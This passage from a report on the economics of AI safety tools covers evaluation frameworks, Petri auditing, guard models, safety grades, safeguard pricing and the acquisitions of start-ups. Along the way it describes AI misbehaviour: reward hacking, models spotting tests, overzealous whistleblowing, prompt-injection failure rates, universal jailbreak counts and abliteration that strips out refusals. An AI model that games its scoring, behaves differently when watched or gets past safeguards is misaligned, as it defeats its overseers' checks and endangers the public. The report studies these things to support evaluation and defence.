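METR also contributes code, so the institute gets something back for its release, unlike the builder in the example of five developers. The institute can also run outsiders' tests without converting them first, because *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues) requires anyone who submits a test to the institute's autonomous systems suite to build it in Inspect.

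Someone has to maintain the free tests. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes groups of five to ten volunteer engineers who spend five weeks converting published tests to Inspect under a project manager. Each new version has to reproduce the original results to within 5 per cent. It often doesn't, because researchers leave out details such as the exact model settings. Someone then has to find out why. To save money, volunteers often check only 10 to 20 per cent of the questions or spend at most $100. UK AISI paid for development and maintenance, and the charity Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the volunteers. Users avoid this work but inherit any mistakes the checks missed.

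New users still have to pay to run the tests, and one run may not be enough. Scores vary partly because some questions are harder than others and a model may answer the same question differently each time. If the variances from these two sources are V and σ², running each question K times reduces the total per question from V + σ² to V + σ²/K. Abbas and colleagues recommend repeating a test until σ²/K is much smaller than V. If V is 0.15 and σ² is 0.10, the total is 0.25 with one run, 0.17 with five and 0.16 with ten, so the last five runs are hardly worth paying for. To find V and σ², users have to run a separate trial of 100 questions, ten times each.

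### Apollo Research's switch

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had already run tens of thousands of test samples with its own framework. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why the organisation gave up that framework after trying Inspect for three months.

Apollo expected to spend weeks moving its old tests to Inspect and fixing new bugs. It would also lose control over the design and might have to wait for other people to add the features it wanted. Its own framework put more emphasis on type safety, which catches some programming errors early, and was simpler because it only had to meet Apollo's needs.

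In return, Apollo would no longer have to solve problems that every evaluator shares, and it could exchange tests with partners without converting them. Apollo also expected Inspect to add secure sandboxes and tools for interpretability tests, which would have taken Apollo months to build. If moving the old tests took six weeks and building those features would have taken six months, Apollo would save about 20 weeks, not counting the trial.

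Part of that saving depended on features that Inspect's developers had not yet built. Apollo had some reason to expect them, because the developers often answered complex questions within hours and added features the morning after Apollo asked for them. Apollo also expected them to maintain the software for at least a few years. Free software can therefore leave its users dependent on the builder's future spending, in this case a government's.

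Inspect also doesn't come with the computers and supporting systems that its users need. In June 2026 UK AISI released its Engineering Playbook, which documents what it had built over two years. Its five layers cover the testing framework itself, isolating dangerous code, controlling access to model providers and its cost, giving researchers somewhere to work, and running very large open models on supercomputers. UK AISI writes that every team attempting serious evaluation had been developing much of this from scratch. The Playbook links to code where it exists, but users still need their own machines and engineers.

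Apollo and METR evaluate models but don't sell them, so their experience is weak evidence about what competing developers will do. Allaire said in 2025 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the maker of Grok used Inspect, but he was describing his own product. Developers' own documents are better evidence, and several mention Petri, a tool that runs on Inspect.

### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to automate tests for behaviour such as deception. Engineers who build such a test by hand have to create a simulated workplace, write the test cases and read the results. Petri does most of that work:

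1. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, such as an AI agent that discovers wrongdoing in its employer's files.
2. An auditor model plays the users and simulates the tools, adapting to whatever the tested model does. It can also go back to an earlier point and try something else.
3. A judge model scores the conversation for deception, flattery and other problems.
4. The researcher reads the most worrying conversations.

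Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 scenarios. Some models tried to report their employer even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5, though Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested, which complicated the comparison. Even if the ranking was right, rivals had a reason to distrust the test because Anthropic built it and Anthropic's own model came first.

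Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and two changes meant to make the tests harder to recognise. A classifier now checks the auditor's messages and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten, and Anthropic rewrote many of the original scenarios. These changes reduced the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested by a median of 47 per cent. But they also made some opportunities to misbehave less obvious, so some models missed them.

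Testing one model this way took 362 conversations, because Anthropic ran 181 scenarios with two different auditors. Three judge models from different companies then produced 1,086 scores. The software is free, but running the auditors and judges costs money. A developer that uses Claude as its auditor pays Anthropic.

Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI used an early version to test Sonnet 4.5 and later made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that Allaire founded, so that people would see its results as neutral. The transfer left Anthropic's scenarios in place, but Anthropic no longer controls what goes into the next version.

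The third version of Petri, which came out with the transfer, also works with Bloom, another free tool from Anthropic, which studies one kind of bad behaviour in depth rather than looking for many as Petri does. A user describes the behaviour, and Bloom writes a varied set of scenarios, runs them and scores the results. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* advises users to publish their full settings with any result, because different starting descriptions produce different tests. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, an add-on called Dish tests coding agents inside the software that customers use, including OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's.

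xAI was using Petri less than three months after version 2.0 came out, even though Anthropic's published results had singled out Grok 4 for misleading users. xAI built an internal tool from it, wrote its own scenarios and worked on making them more realistic. Some of the results were unflattering. When the instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for Grok 4.1. Neither the Grok 4.6 card nor SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports an audit of this kind, though the company may still run them privately.

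Others have adapted Petri too. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes Gram, a tool that builds on Petri and tries to overcome three of its limitations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 320 audits per model, using scenarios in which the model could weaken a control it didn't need to touch for its task. The developers discarded audits in which the model seemed to know it was being tested, the set-up was faulty or the model never reached the point of decision. Adapting Petri takes more work than downloading it, though much less than inventing an automated auditor.

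New users also have to learn how far to trust the results. According to *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), Petri's absolute scores change with the mix of scenarios, and comparisons between models are more informative. A developer that writes its own scenarios therefore can't compare its score with a rival's published score. It has to test other models on the same scenarios, as xAI did with its older models. The paper also reports that a weak auditor model limits what Petri can find. Giving the auditor more information doesn't necessarily help. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), giving it a codebase sometimes made it less successful at drawing out the behaviour under study, and showing it the tested model's past conversations had no convincing benefit.

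### Open guard models and ROOST

A guard model labels or blocks harmful inputs and outputs of another model. Some free ones, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, are already trained to recognise certain categories of harm. A company with different rules has usually had to collect examples of violations and train a classifier, then repeat the work whenever the rules changed. *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025) describes how gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, avoids this by reading and applying a written policy. A shop that doesn't want its chatbot to reveal how it decides on refunds can add a sentence to the policy.

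The shop still has to run the guard model, which probably needs more computing power than a small single-purpose classifier because it reads and interprets a policy for every message. A company with a lot of traffic and stable rules may therefore be better off training its own classifier.

Attackers can also download the model and try hundreds of thousands of prompts on their own computers until one gets through. Attacks developed on open models sometimes work on private ones. David Krueger, an AI safety professor, told Nolan that the release could help attackers as well as defenders. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some short-term harm but stronger defences in the long run, because more people can find and fix weaknesses. Robert Trager, whose models of AI races were discussed earlier, argued that determined attackers succeed anyway. He and his colleagues had stumbled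 on a method that bypassed the major developers' safeguards about 95 per cent of the time.

Trager's argument is convincing for a shop, whose chatbot mostly deals with less determined people. It is less convincing for biological weapons, where a single determined attacker could do enormous harm, and where Anthropic's classifiers have shown that a safeguard can make attacks much harder. François and colleagues compare open AI safety tools with open cybersecurity tools, which most security experts believe help defenders more than attackers. The comparison fits guard models less well, because attackers who have a copy of a guard model can practise getting past it, whereas a program that searches for software flaws still works when attackers have a copy.

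Another objection is that one company's idea of safety could become everyone's. This applies mainly to guard models with built-in categories. A business that uses gpt-oss-safeguard writes its own rules, although OpenAI's training still affects how the model interprets them.

Robust Open Online Safety Tools, or ROOST, is a non-profit that launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025 to build and maintain open safety tools. Surman and Bdeir say in *ROOST* that many start-ups, non-profits and governments lack even the basic tools that large technology companies have. Among other things, ROOST aims to help organisations remove images of child sexual abuse from the data used to train AI models. It also offers hands-on help from technical experts, which users don't get by just downloading a tool.

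Technology companies and charities fund ROOST together. Mozilla, which published the piece by Surman and Bdeir, gave a small grant for the research at Columbia that led to ROOST. Sharing the cost helps with the problem in the five-developer example, but each company is still tempted to leave the payments to others because it can use the tools without contributing.

### Why competitors release or withhold tools

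Anthropic says it released Petri partly because no single organisation can check every way an AI system might fail. It asked outsiders to contribute scenarios, which could also improve its own tests. Avoiding the industry-wide backlash it warned investors about would be another motive.

A release can also weaken a competitor. According to Nolan, some people suspected that OpenAI released its guard models partly to reduce Anthropic's advantage with business customers, who associated Claude with strong safeguards. In July 2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures had estimated that Anthropic had 32 per cent of the business market and OpenAI 25 per cent. OpenAI said the release was for everyone's benefit. There is no direct evidence that it aimed to weaken Anthropic, but doing so would make commercial sense, because OpenAI earns its money from its main models and can afford to give away a safeguard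 if that makes a rival's safeguards less distinctive.

The most obvious reason to withhold a tool is that it would help attackers. UK AISI gives away Inspect but, according to Husain, keeps a package of jailbreaking techniques for internal use. Publishing a test can also spoil it, because later models may see the questions in training and may recognise the test more easily. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) found evidence that recognising a test had changed its model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. Most were external tests with public materials, and Meta thought this might have contributed. Abbas and colleagues would like a trusted system for sharing private tests, but in 2025 there was no standard one.

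Keeping a test private also has commercial advantages. On HackerBench, SpaceXAI's internal cybersecurity test, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9 per cent of harmful or borderline requests and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 35.7 per cent. SpaceXAI can publish that comparison without OpenAI being able to rerun the test and check it. The card doesn't explain why HackerBench is private, but one reason may be that publishing hacking tasks could be dangerous.

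### What does not transfer

Some of the things that make a safety tool useful stay with the builder even when it publishes everything it can:

- **Expert staff.** Someone has to decide whether a disturbing conversation reveals a real problem or a badly written scenario. Abbas and colleagues found that even judging the quality of a published test often takes specialist knowledge.
- **Private data.** xAI started from real user conversations to build one of its tests for flattery. A developer with few users can't do the same, and one with many may not be allowed to share their conversations.
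- **Access to activations.** Deployers that rent a model usually lack this access, so a published probe is no use to them.
- **Retraining for each model.** Google DeepMind's free Gemma Scope contains sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into patterns that people may be able to interpret. It trained them on its open Gemma 2 models. Developers of other models can reuse the method but have to train their own versions, and may have to do so again for each new model.

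A large rival developer already has most of these things, so a released tool mainly saves it the work of inventing one. A small deployer can gain more relative to its budget, because it could never have paid for that work. But it may be able to use only the tools that don't need access to a model's internals, such as guard models and Petri.

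## Whether developers with weak safeguards take up free tools

Developers with weak safeguards have so far shown little sign of catching up when builders give their tools away, which suggests that price may not be the main obstacle. In one well-known ranking, Meta improved between late 2025 and mid-2026, but three other companies near the bottom fell further behind. One of them was xAI, which had already started using Petri, Anthropic's free auditing tool.

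### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, which range from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. The Institute is a non-profit that wants to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much each indicator should count, and the Institute averaged their grades.

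| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, summer 2026 | Outside testing before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− (0.88) | F | None, according to Z.ai |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− (0.87) | F | None disclosed |
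| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D− | None disclosed |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | None disclosed |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | None disclosed |

Only Meta's grade rose. OpenAI's fell slightly, because it scored 2.28 and a C+ requires 2.3 (the Institute still calls this a C+ in its text). DeepSeek needed at least 1.0 for its D in the winter, so its score has fallen by at least half a point. xAI's has fallen by at least a third of a point.

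The two editions share 35 indicators, so they are largely comparable. The Institute added one indicator on major safety incidents and one on military use, both in the "current harms" area. xAI failed that area, partly because of reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children. Some of xAI's drop may therefore come from the new indicators.

It may also be too early to see much effect. Petri and OpenAI's free guard model came out in October 2025, less than nine months before the Institute stopped collecting evidence. But the testing software Inspect had been free for two years by then.

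Many of these grades cover things unrelated to tools, such as whistleblower policies. The risk assessment grade is a better guide because free tools can help directly with two of its six indicators: testing for dangerous abilities, and making sure the tests bring out everything the model can do. The other four, which need people and money, are controlled trials of whether a model helps people cause harm, independent review of the company's own tests, outside testing, and rewards for people who find flaws. None of the nine companies reported an independent review of its tests, or a controlled trial on the flagship model that the Institute examined.

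Companies can also get low grades because they disclose little. xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the survey, and the Future of Life Institute admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. According to the institute's records, Z.ai released the version of its GLM-5 model that it had last tested for safety, but gave no details of those tests.

### What developers do with free tests

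The companies with the best grades also use many free tools. Google DeepMind used RE-Bench, a set of research tasks from METR, to test whether Gemini 3.1 Pro could speed up AI research, and ran the tasks on METR's own software with few changes. Meta used MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions that OpenAI also uses. Anthropic, Meta and xAI all used Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Free tests save the leaders money too, which is one reason the tests don't close the gap between them and developers with weak safeguards.

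The leading developers also do testing that they can't download. Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists probe Claude Opus 4.7 for help with weapons. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's answers about laboratory procedures with those of 19 people with PhDs. xAI, by contrast, tested Grok 4.1 mostly with public tests such as Cybench and MASK, a test of lying under pressure. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, including a lack of any data on whether the model could do AI research. The reviewers also found no procedure at xAI that linked a bad result to a decision about release.

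Two companies can also use the same test for different purposes. CyberGym is a public test of whether a model can find flaws in real software. Anthropic ran it to assess the risk from Claude Opus 4.7 and experimented with limiting the model's hacking ability during training. Z.ai reported GLM-5's score of 43.2 per cent in a technical report, but the Future of Life Institute found that the result was unrelated to risk assessment. The test's price can't explain this difference in how the companies used it.

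Bug bounties are another example. xAI pays outsiders who report security problems, an average of $7,500 to $20,000 for the most serious, but reports about its models' behaviour don't qualify. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. xAI already had the money and staff to run a bounty programme, but chose not to include safety in it.

### Attacks on finished models

Outsiders can also attack a model after its release, so the result doesn't depend on what the company discloses. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, tested four leading closed models this way (closed models are those whose weights the developer keeps private). Its researchers combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks per model, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if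 it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biological weapons.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

FAR.AI argues that developers could prevent these failures with existing engineering. The attack techniques were public, and two of the four companies had blocked all of them. FAR.AI deliberately used basic attacks, so the results don't show that Claude and GPT are secure against a more inventive attacker.

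Google's result is harder to explain. A few months earlier, Google DeepMind had published probes that detect cyberattacks using very little compute, so it had both the technique and the staff. FAR.AI tested from outside, so it couldn't tell whether those probes were running on the version it attacked. Even if they were, they covered only one of the five areas and were weak against automated attacks.

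### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan, an AI security company, compares models on 17 criteria in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. It developed 12 of the tests with Nvidia, a chipmaker that also releases open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan pays for the public assessments itself and has the final say over the conclusions.

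Two of the criteria concern AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent follows them. The table gives some of the best and worst results. The Kimi figure comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

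| Test | Model | Weights | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Reward hacking | Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 4.1% |
| Reward hacking | xAI Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Reward hacking | Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |
| Prompt injection | Google Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 2.3% |
| Prompt injection | Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 64.7% |
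| Prompt injection | Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Open | 94.3% |

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models were generally easier to attack with prompt injection. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot also did badly on reward hacking, but the two worst models on that measure were closed. The headline's description of open models as "faring worst" is therefore fair for prompt injection but only partly true of reward hacking.

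The reward hacking test has only 25 scenarios. Since 0.8 per cent of 25 is less than one, Gray Swan must have run each scenario several times, but repetition doesn't make the test broader. Small differences between models may therefore mean little, though the difference between Claude's 4.1 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8 per cent is too large to dismiss. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a rate close to zero because agents get so many chances to cheat in ordinary work. An agent with 100 chances a day would cheat about four times at Claude's rate and 63 times at Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

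Free tools can measure reward hacking much better than they can fix it. Gray Swan points out that models often learn it in training, when a developer rewards them for passing a check that they can pass without doing the work. To stop this, each developer has to find and replace the faulty checks in its own training. Nvidia's result also shows that a company can help build safety tests and still release a model that does badly on one of Gray Swan's criteria.

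### Chinese developers and open weights

Alibaba builds safety tools but lags on safety itself. It gives away Qwen3Guard, a guard model, but published no tests of dangerous abilities for the flagship model that the Future of Life Institute examined. Reviewers did credit it with better safety scores than they had expected and with disclosing more than its peers about how its models misbehave. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to return the institute's survey. The others may not have responded partly because Chinese companies file security assessments with regulators and make fewer voluntary commitments in public.

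Z.ai's later model, GLM-5.3, is the most worrying case. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open-weight models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also rated GLM-5.3 highly for cyber capability, which supports the claim that the model is powerful but doesn't show that its safeguards are weak.

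In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 came close to the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users because of that ability. In tests on part of Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

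Kumari also describes how Anthropic weakened GLM-5.3's refusals with abliteration, a technique that alters the weights directly. The altered model could still do most of its normal work. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count thousands of such altered models on Hugging Face, including hundreds made from gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

Open weights therefore limit what a developer can gain from the tools whose running costs have fallen furthest. An activation probe or a classifier cascade protects a model only while whoever runs the model chooses to use it. Z.ai could add one to its own online service, but a person who downloads GLM-5.3 can leave it out. Safeguards that stay in the weights are less developed, and developers of open-weight models have no mature free tool of this kind to adopt. Özcan and colleagues mention designs that resist tampering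 and methods for erasing dangerous knowledge, but critics say that these either make models less useful or are too easy to get around.

Developers who release open weights can still test a model before release, when testing matters most because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests. It trained a copy to carry out malicious tasks, and released the model after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. All three companies were releasing open weights, so that can't explain the difference.

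### What adoption figures can show

Safety policies are even easier to copy than software. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced a frontier safety framework, a policy on how they will test and control their most capable models. More than half of these frameworks had appeared that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Anyone can read and borrow from them, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai still had none when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence.

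According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is also uncertain how much safer a framework makes a company, because most frameworks are new, companies publish little about how they apply them, and there are no standard outside audits. Frameworks also rarely set numerical risk limits like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, so outsiders can't easily tell when a company has broken its own policy.

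Usage statistics for software are a worse guide. Engineers can download a tool once and copy it to an internal server for their whole company, while an automated system may download the same tool thousands of times. Starring a project on the code-sharing site GitHub does little more than bookmark it. Contributor counts include people who don't build models, such as the METR staff who work on Inspect.

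Even daily use of a tool doesn't show that a developer used it before a release, or on the version customers got. Google DeepMind, for example, changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its last round of safety tests, though it disclosed the changes. The best public evidence is a model card in which the developer names the tool, identifies the model version it tested and explains what it did about bad results. Grok 4.20 is the latest xAI model with such evidence for the use of Petri.

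Attacks by outsiders show how well a finished model resists, but not which tools the developer used or how well the model would have resisted without them. To measure the effect of a free tool, researchers would need results for a developer before and after it adopted the tool, and for similar developers that did not adopt it.

### Computing, staff and motive

Computing cost doesn't explain the gap well, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford to run cheap classifiers and a standard set of agent tests.

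A shortage of staff is more plausible, since free tools still need people who can adapt them and judge the results. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The company built its own version of Petri, so it must have had some capable engineers, but perhaps too few to fix any problems they found. Staffing can't be the whole explanation either, because Alibaba and Z.ai both failed risk assessment even though reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams.

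A lack of motive fits more of the evidence. It would explain why xAI leaves model behaviour out of its reward programme, why Z.ai published a hacking score without assessing the risk, and why four companies have no framework. Mistral's leaders have consistently played down the risks of frontier AI, according to the Institute. Even the leading developers' motives depend on their rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

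Customers may also affect which safeguards a company takes seriously. Google's newest models resist prompt injection, which hurts the businesses that use agents, better than any others Gray Swan tested. But breaking an earlier Gemini model's safeguards against helping to build a weapon, which would hurt people who aren't Google's customers, cost less than $300. The two tests used different models several months apart, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

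Meta, the only company whose grade rose, did much more than download free tools. It hired at least eight outside organisations to help test Muse Spark or assess its risks, and reviewers noticed that its attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed after a leadership reshuffle. Money, motive and staff probably all helped, but one case isn't enough to show how much each mattered. ROOST's hands-on help with its free tools could provide a better test. If lagging developers accept the help and their models improve, they were probably short of staff, but if they turn it down, lack of motive is the more likely explanation.

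## What safety tools sell for and who earns the money

Deployers, the firms that build products on models they did not train, can buy a basic safeguard for a few cents per thousand messages or get one for free. Most public prices are the ones deployers pay. Model developers rarely disclose what they pay for outside testing, and some of the best-known evaluators don't charge them.

### Prices for deployers

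OpenAI charges nothing for its moderation service, which labels harmful text and images. The checks don't count towards a customer's monthly usage limits, according to OpenAI's *Is the Moderation endpoint free to use?* Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell similar services, often called guardrails, through their cloud businesses. The table shows the cost of screening 1,000 texts of 1,000 characters each.

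| Service | Earlier price | Price in August 2026 | Free each month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI moderation | – | Free | No charge at any volume |
| Google Model Armor | – | About $0.025 | 2 million tokens |
| Amazon content filters | $0.75 (until December 2024) | $0.15 | – |
| Amazon denied topics | $1.00 (until December 2024) | $0.15 | – |
| Microsoft Content Safety | $0.75 (May 2023) | $0.38 | 5,000 texts |

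Amazon's current prices come from *Amazon Bedrock*, published by AWS, its cloud business. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* lists 10 cents per million tokens, converted in the table at four characters per token. Microsoft's launch price comes from Zarfati's *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (2023), its current price from a Turbo360 cost guide, and its free allowance from Microsoft itself.

The price cut of "up to 85%" that Amazon announced in December 2024 applied in full to only one filter. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) lists reductions of 85 per cent for denied topics, the subjects a deployer tells its chatbot to avoid, and 80 per cent for the general content filters. The earlier prices in the table are calculated from those percentages.

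By August 2026, Amazon had improved the two filters without changing their list prices. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) describes a new version that handles misspelt words better, supports up to 60 languages and costs the same as the old one. Amazon has also started to sell some checks separately, at 7 cents for content filters and 8 cents for detecting attacks. Together they cost 15 cents, so only customers who need just one of them save money. Prices also still varied by location after the cut. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists the older filters at about 26 euro cents in Amazon's separate European cloud.

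Amazon used to charge the same for content filters as Microsoft did at launch. Both companies have since lowered their prices, which could be due to competition or cheaper computing. Deployers gained in either case. At list prices, a deployer that screens a billion texts a month would pay Amazon $150,000, down from $750,000 before the cut, and would pay Google about $25,000.

The price difference between Amazon and Google is larger for short messages. Amazon charges for a full unit of 1,000 characters even when a message is shorter, whereas Google charges by the token. Filtering a 100-character message costs about 60 times as much with Amazon as with Google. The services don't do identical work, though, and a cheap filter may be poor value if it misses attacks or blocks paying customers.

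How much these prices matter to a deployer depends on the model it rents. Suppose a question and its answer are each 1,000 characters long, or about 250 tokens. Screening both with Amazon's content filters costs 0.03 cents. The exchange costs 0.45 cents with Claude Sonnet 5, at its standard price on Amazon's platform, so screening adds about 7 per cent. With GLM 4.7 Flash, a small model from Z.ai, the exchange costs about 0.012 cents, so screening costs two and a half times as much as the exchange. Deployers of cheap models therefore have the strongest reason to look for a free filter or to skip screening.

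Even when a filter is free to use, someone pays to run it. LLM Gateway, which resells access to other companies' models, used to pass on moderation checks without charge, but in August 2026 it began charging a thousandth of a cent for each. *Moderations Pricing From August 7* (LLM Gateway, 2026) explains that the checks are "cheap upstream but not free to serve", because the company still has to route and log every request.

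Large cloud firms can include such costs in the price of a larger product. Google includes Model Armor with Security Command Center, a broader security product, with a listed allowance of 3 billion tokens a month. Those tokens would cost only $300 at the standalone price. Google probably gains more from the filter by attracting customers to its other security products than by selling it separately.

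### Free tools with paid extras

Companies that sell testing tools often give away a basic program and charge for something that goes with it. In these tools, "probe" means a test attack sent to a model, not an activation probe.

Promptfoo is a popular tool for testing AI applications and agents, and a software team can set it to run whenever the code changes. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) reports that Promptfoo is free for up to 10,000 probes a month and now belongs to OpenAI. A team that sends 500 probes after every change could check 20 changes a month without paying for the software, though it would still pay for the model's answers.

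The comparison covers ten open-source tools and six commercial platforms. Several of the free tools come from companies that make their money elsewhere, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Tencent. Among the commercial platforms, only Enkrypt AI publishes its prices. It offers a free plan, plans at $149 and $1,499 a month, and custom terms for large companies.

Mozilla's AI security customers pay mostly for early access to new attacks. Its AI security team, 0DIN, runs a bounty programme that pays outside researchers who find new ways to manipulate AI systems. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* describes a free scanner with 179 community probes and six more from the bounty programme. Paying customers get a version that Mozilla runs for them, with nearly 500 probes for techniques that are not yet public. Mozilla plans to add probes to the free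 library as it discloses the techniques.

This lets Mozilla give away a great deal and still have something to sell, but it has to keep buying new attacks because a probe loses much of its commercial value once anyone can download it. If a builder released its scanner and stopped looking for attacks, customers could soon get everything it offered for free.

Mozilla is also a later user, because it built the scanner on garak, Nvidia's free testing tool. It added a graphical interface, scheduled scans and reports. Nvidia had already paid for much of the engineering, and Mozilla can now charge for a service that depends on that work. Mozilla says keeping its tools private would have made 0DIN only slightly stronger and the wider internet weaker. It also offers companies free security assessments, which probably help it find customers.

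People will also pay for hosting when the code is free. Anyone can download OpenAI's guard model gpt-oss-safeguard, but Amazon earns a fee for running it, charging 7 cents per million tokens read and 20 cents per million written for the smaller version. Suppose a shop has a policy of 1,000 tokens, its messages average 250 tokens and the guard model writes 100 tokens about each. Screening 1,000 messages then costs about 11 cents, somewhat less than with Amazon's own content filters.

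Amazon makes a similar charge for testing. It provides automatic scores at no extra cost, but customers whose own staff judge a model's answers pay 21 cents per completed task to use Amazon's platform.

Support and trust are harder to price. A small company may pay someone to set up a free scanner and explain the results. It may also want an outside report, because its customers have less reason to believe a test the company ran on itself. A specialist can build a reputation for trustworthy reports without owning a cloud business, but usually has to find customers one at a time.

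### Who bought the start-ups

Larger companies have bought, or agreed to buy, three of the six commercial platforms in Agent Security Index's comparison. In November 2025, Zscaler, a cybersecurity company, announced its purchase of SPLX. In August 2026, Anaconda, which distributes software for data scientists, announced that it was buying Enkrypt AI. In November 2026, CrowdStrike, another cybersecurity company, signed an agreement to buy Dreadnode but had not completed the purchase. Agent Security Index gives no price for these three deals or for OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo.

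Without prices, the deals are weak evidence that builders did well. A list of acquisitions would include a start-up that raised $20 million from investors and sold for $200 million, but also one that raised the same amount and sold for $10 million, losing its investors half their money.

All four buyers already had other products and customers, the complementary assets that Teece thought would decide who profits. A cybersecurity company can sell AI testing to businesses that already trust it with their networks, whereas a start-up has to win each of those customers. This suggests that the tools are worth more as part of a larger business, though the start-ups' owners may have received part of that extra value in the sale price.

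Such tools may also pay outside a larger business. Mindgard, Adversa AI and Gray Swan, the other three companies in the comparison, were still independent in November 2026. Investors are also backing some evaluators directly. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks, announced a $40 million funding round in August and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). But Vals AI mainly measures how well models do the work of particular industries, so its growth may reflect demand for capable models more than for safe ones.

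OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo also raises a question of trust, because the tool can test applications built on rival models. Anthropic, by contrast, gave up control of Petri for the sake of neutrality. Promptfoo's open licence reduces this concern, since rivals can inspect the code or develop their own copy, but OpenAI now decides what goes into the official version.

### Who pays the evaluators

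Sales to model developers are much harder to follow because the few buyers negotiate individual contracts instead of paying a list price. Gray Swan, for example, sells testing and runtime protection but publishes no prices. Its self-funded Frontier Hazard Tracker is good publicity, but it covers some developers that are potential customers.

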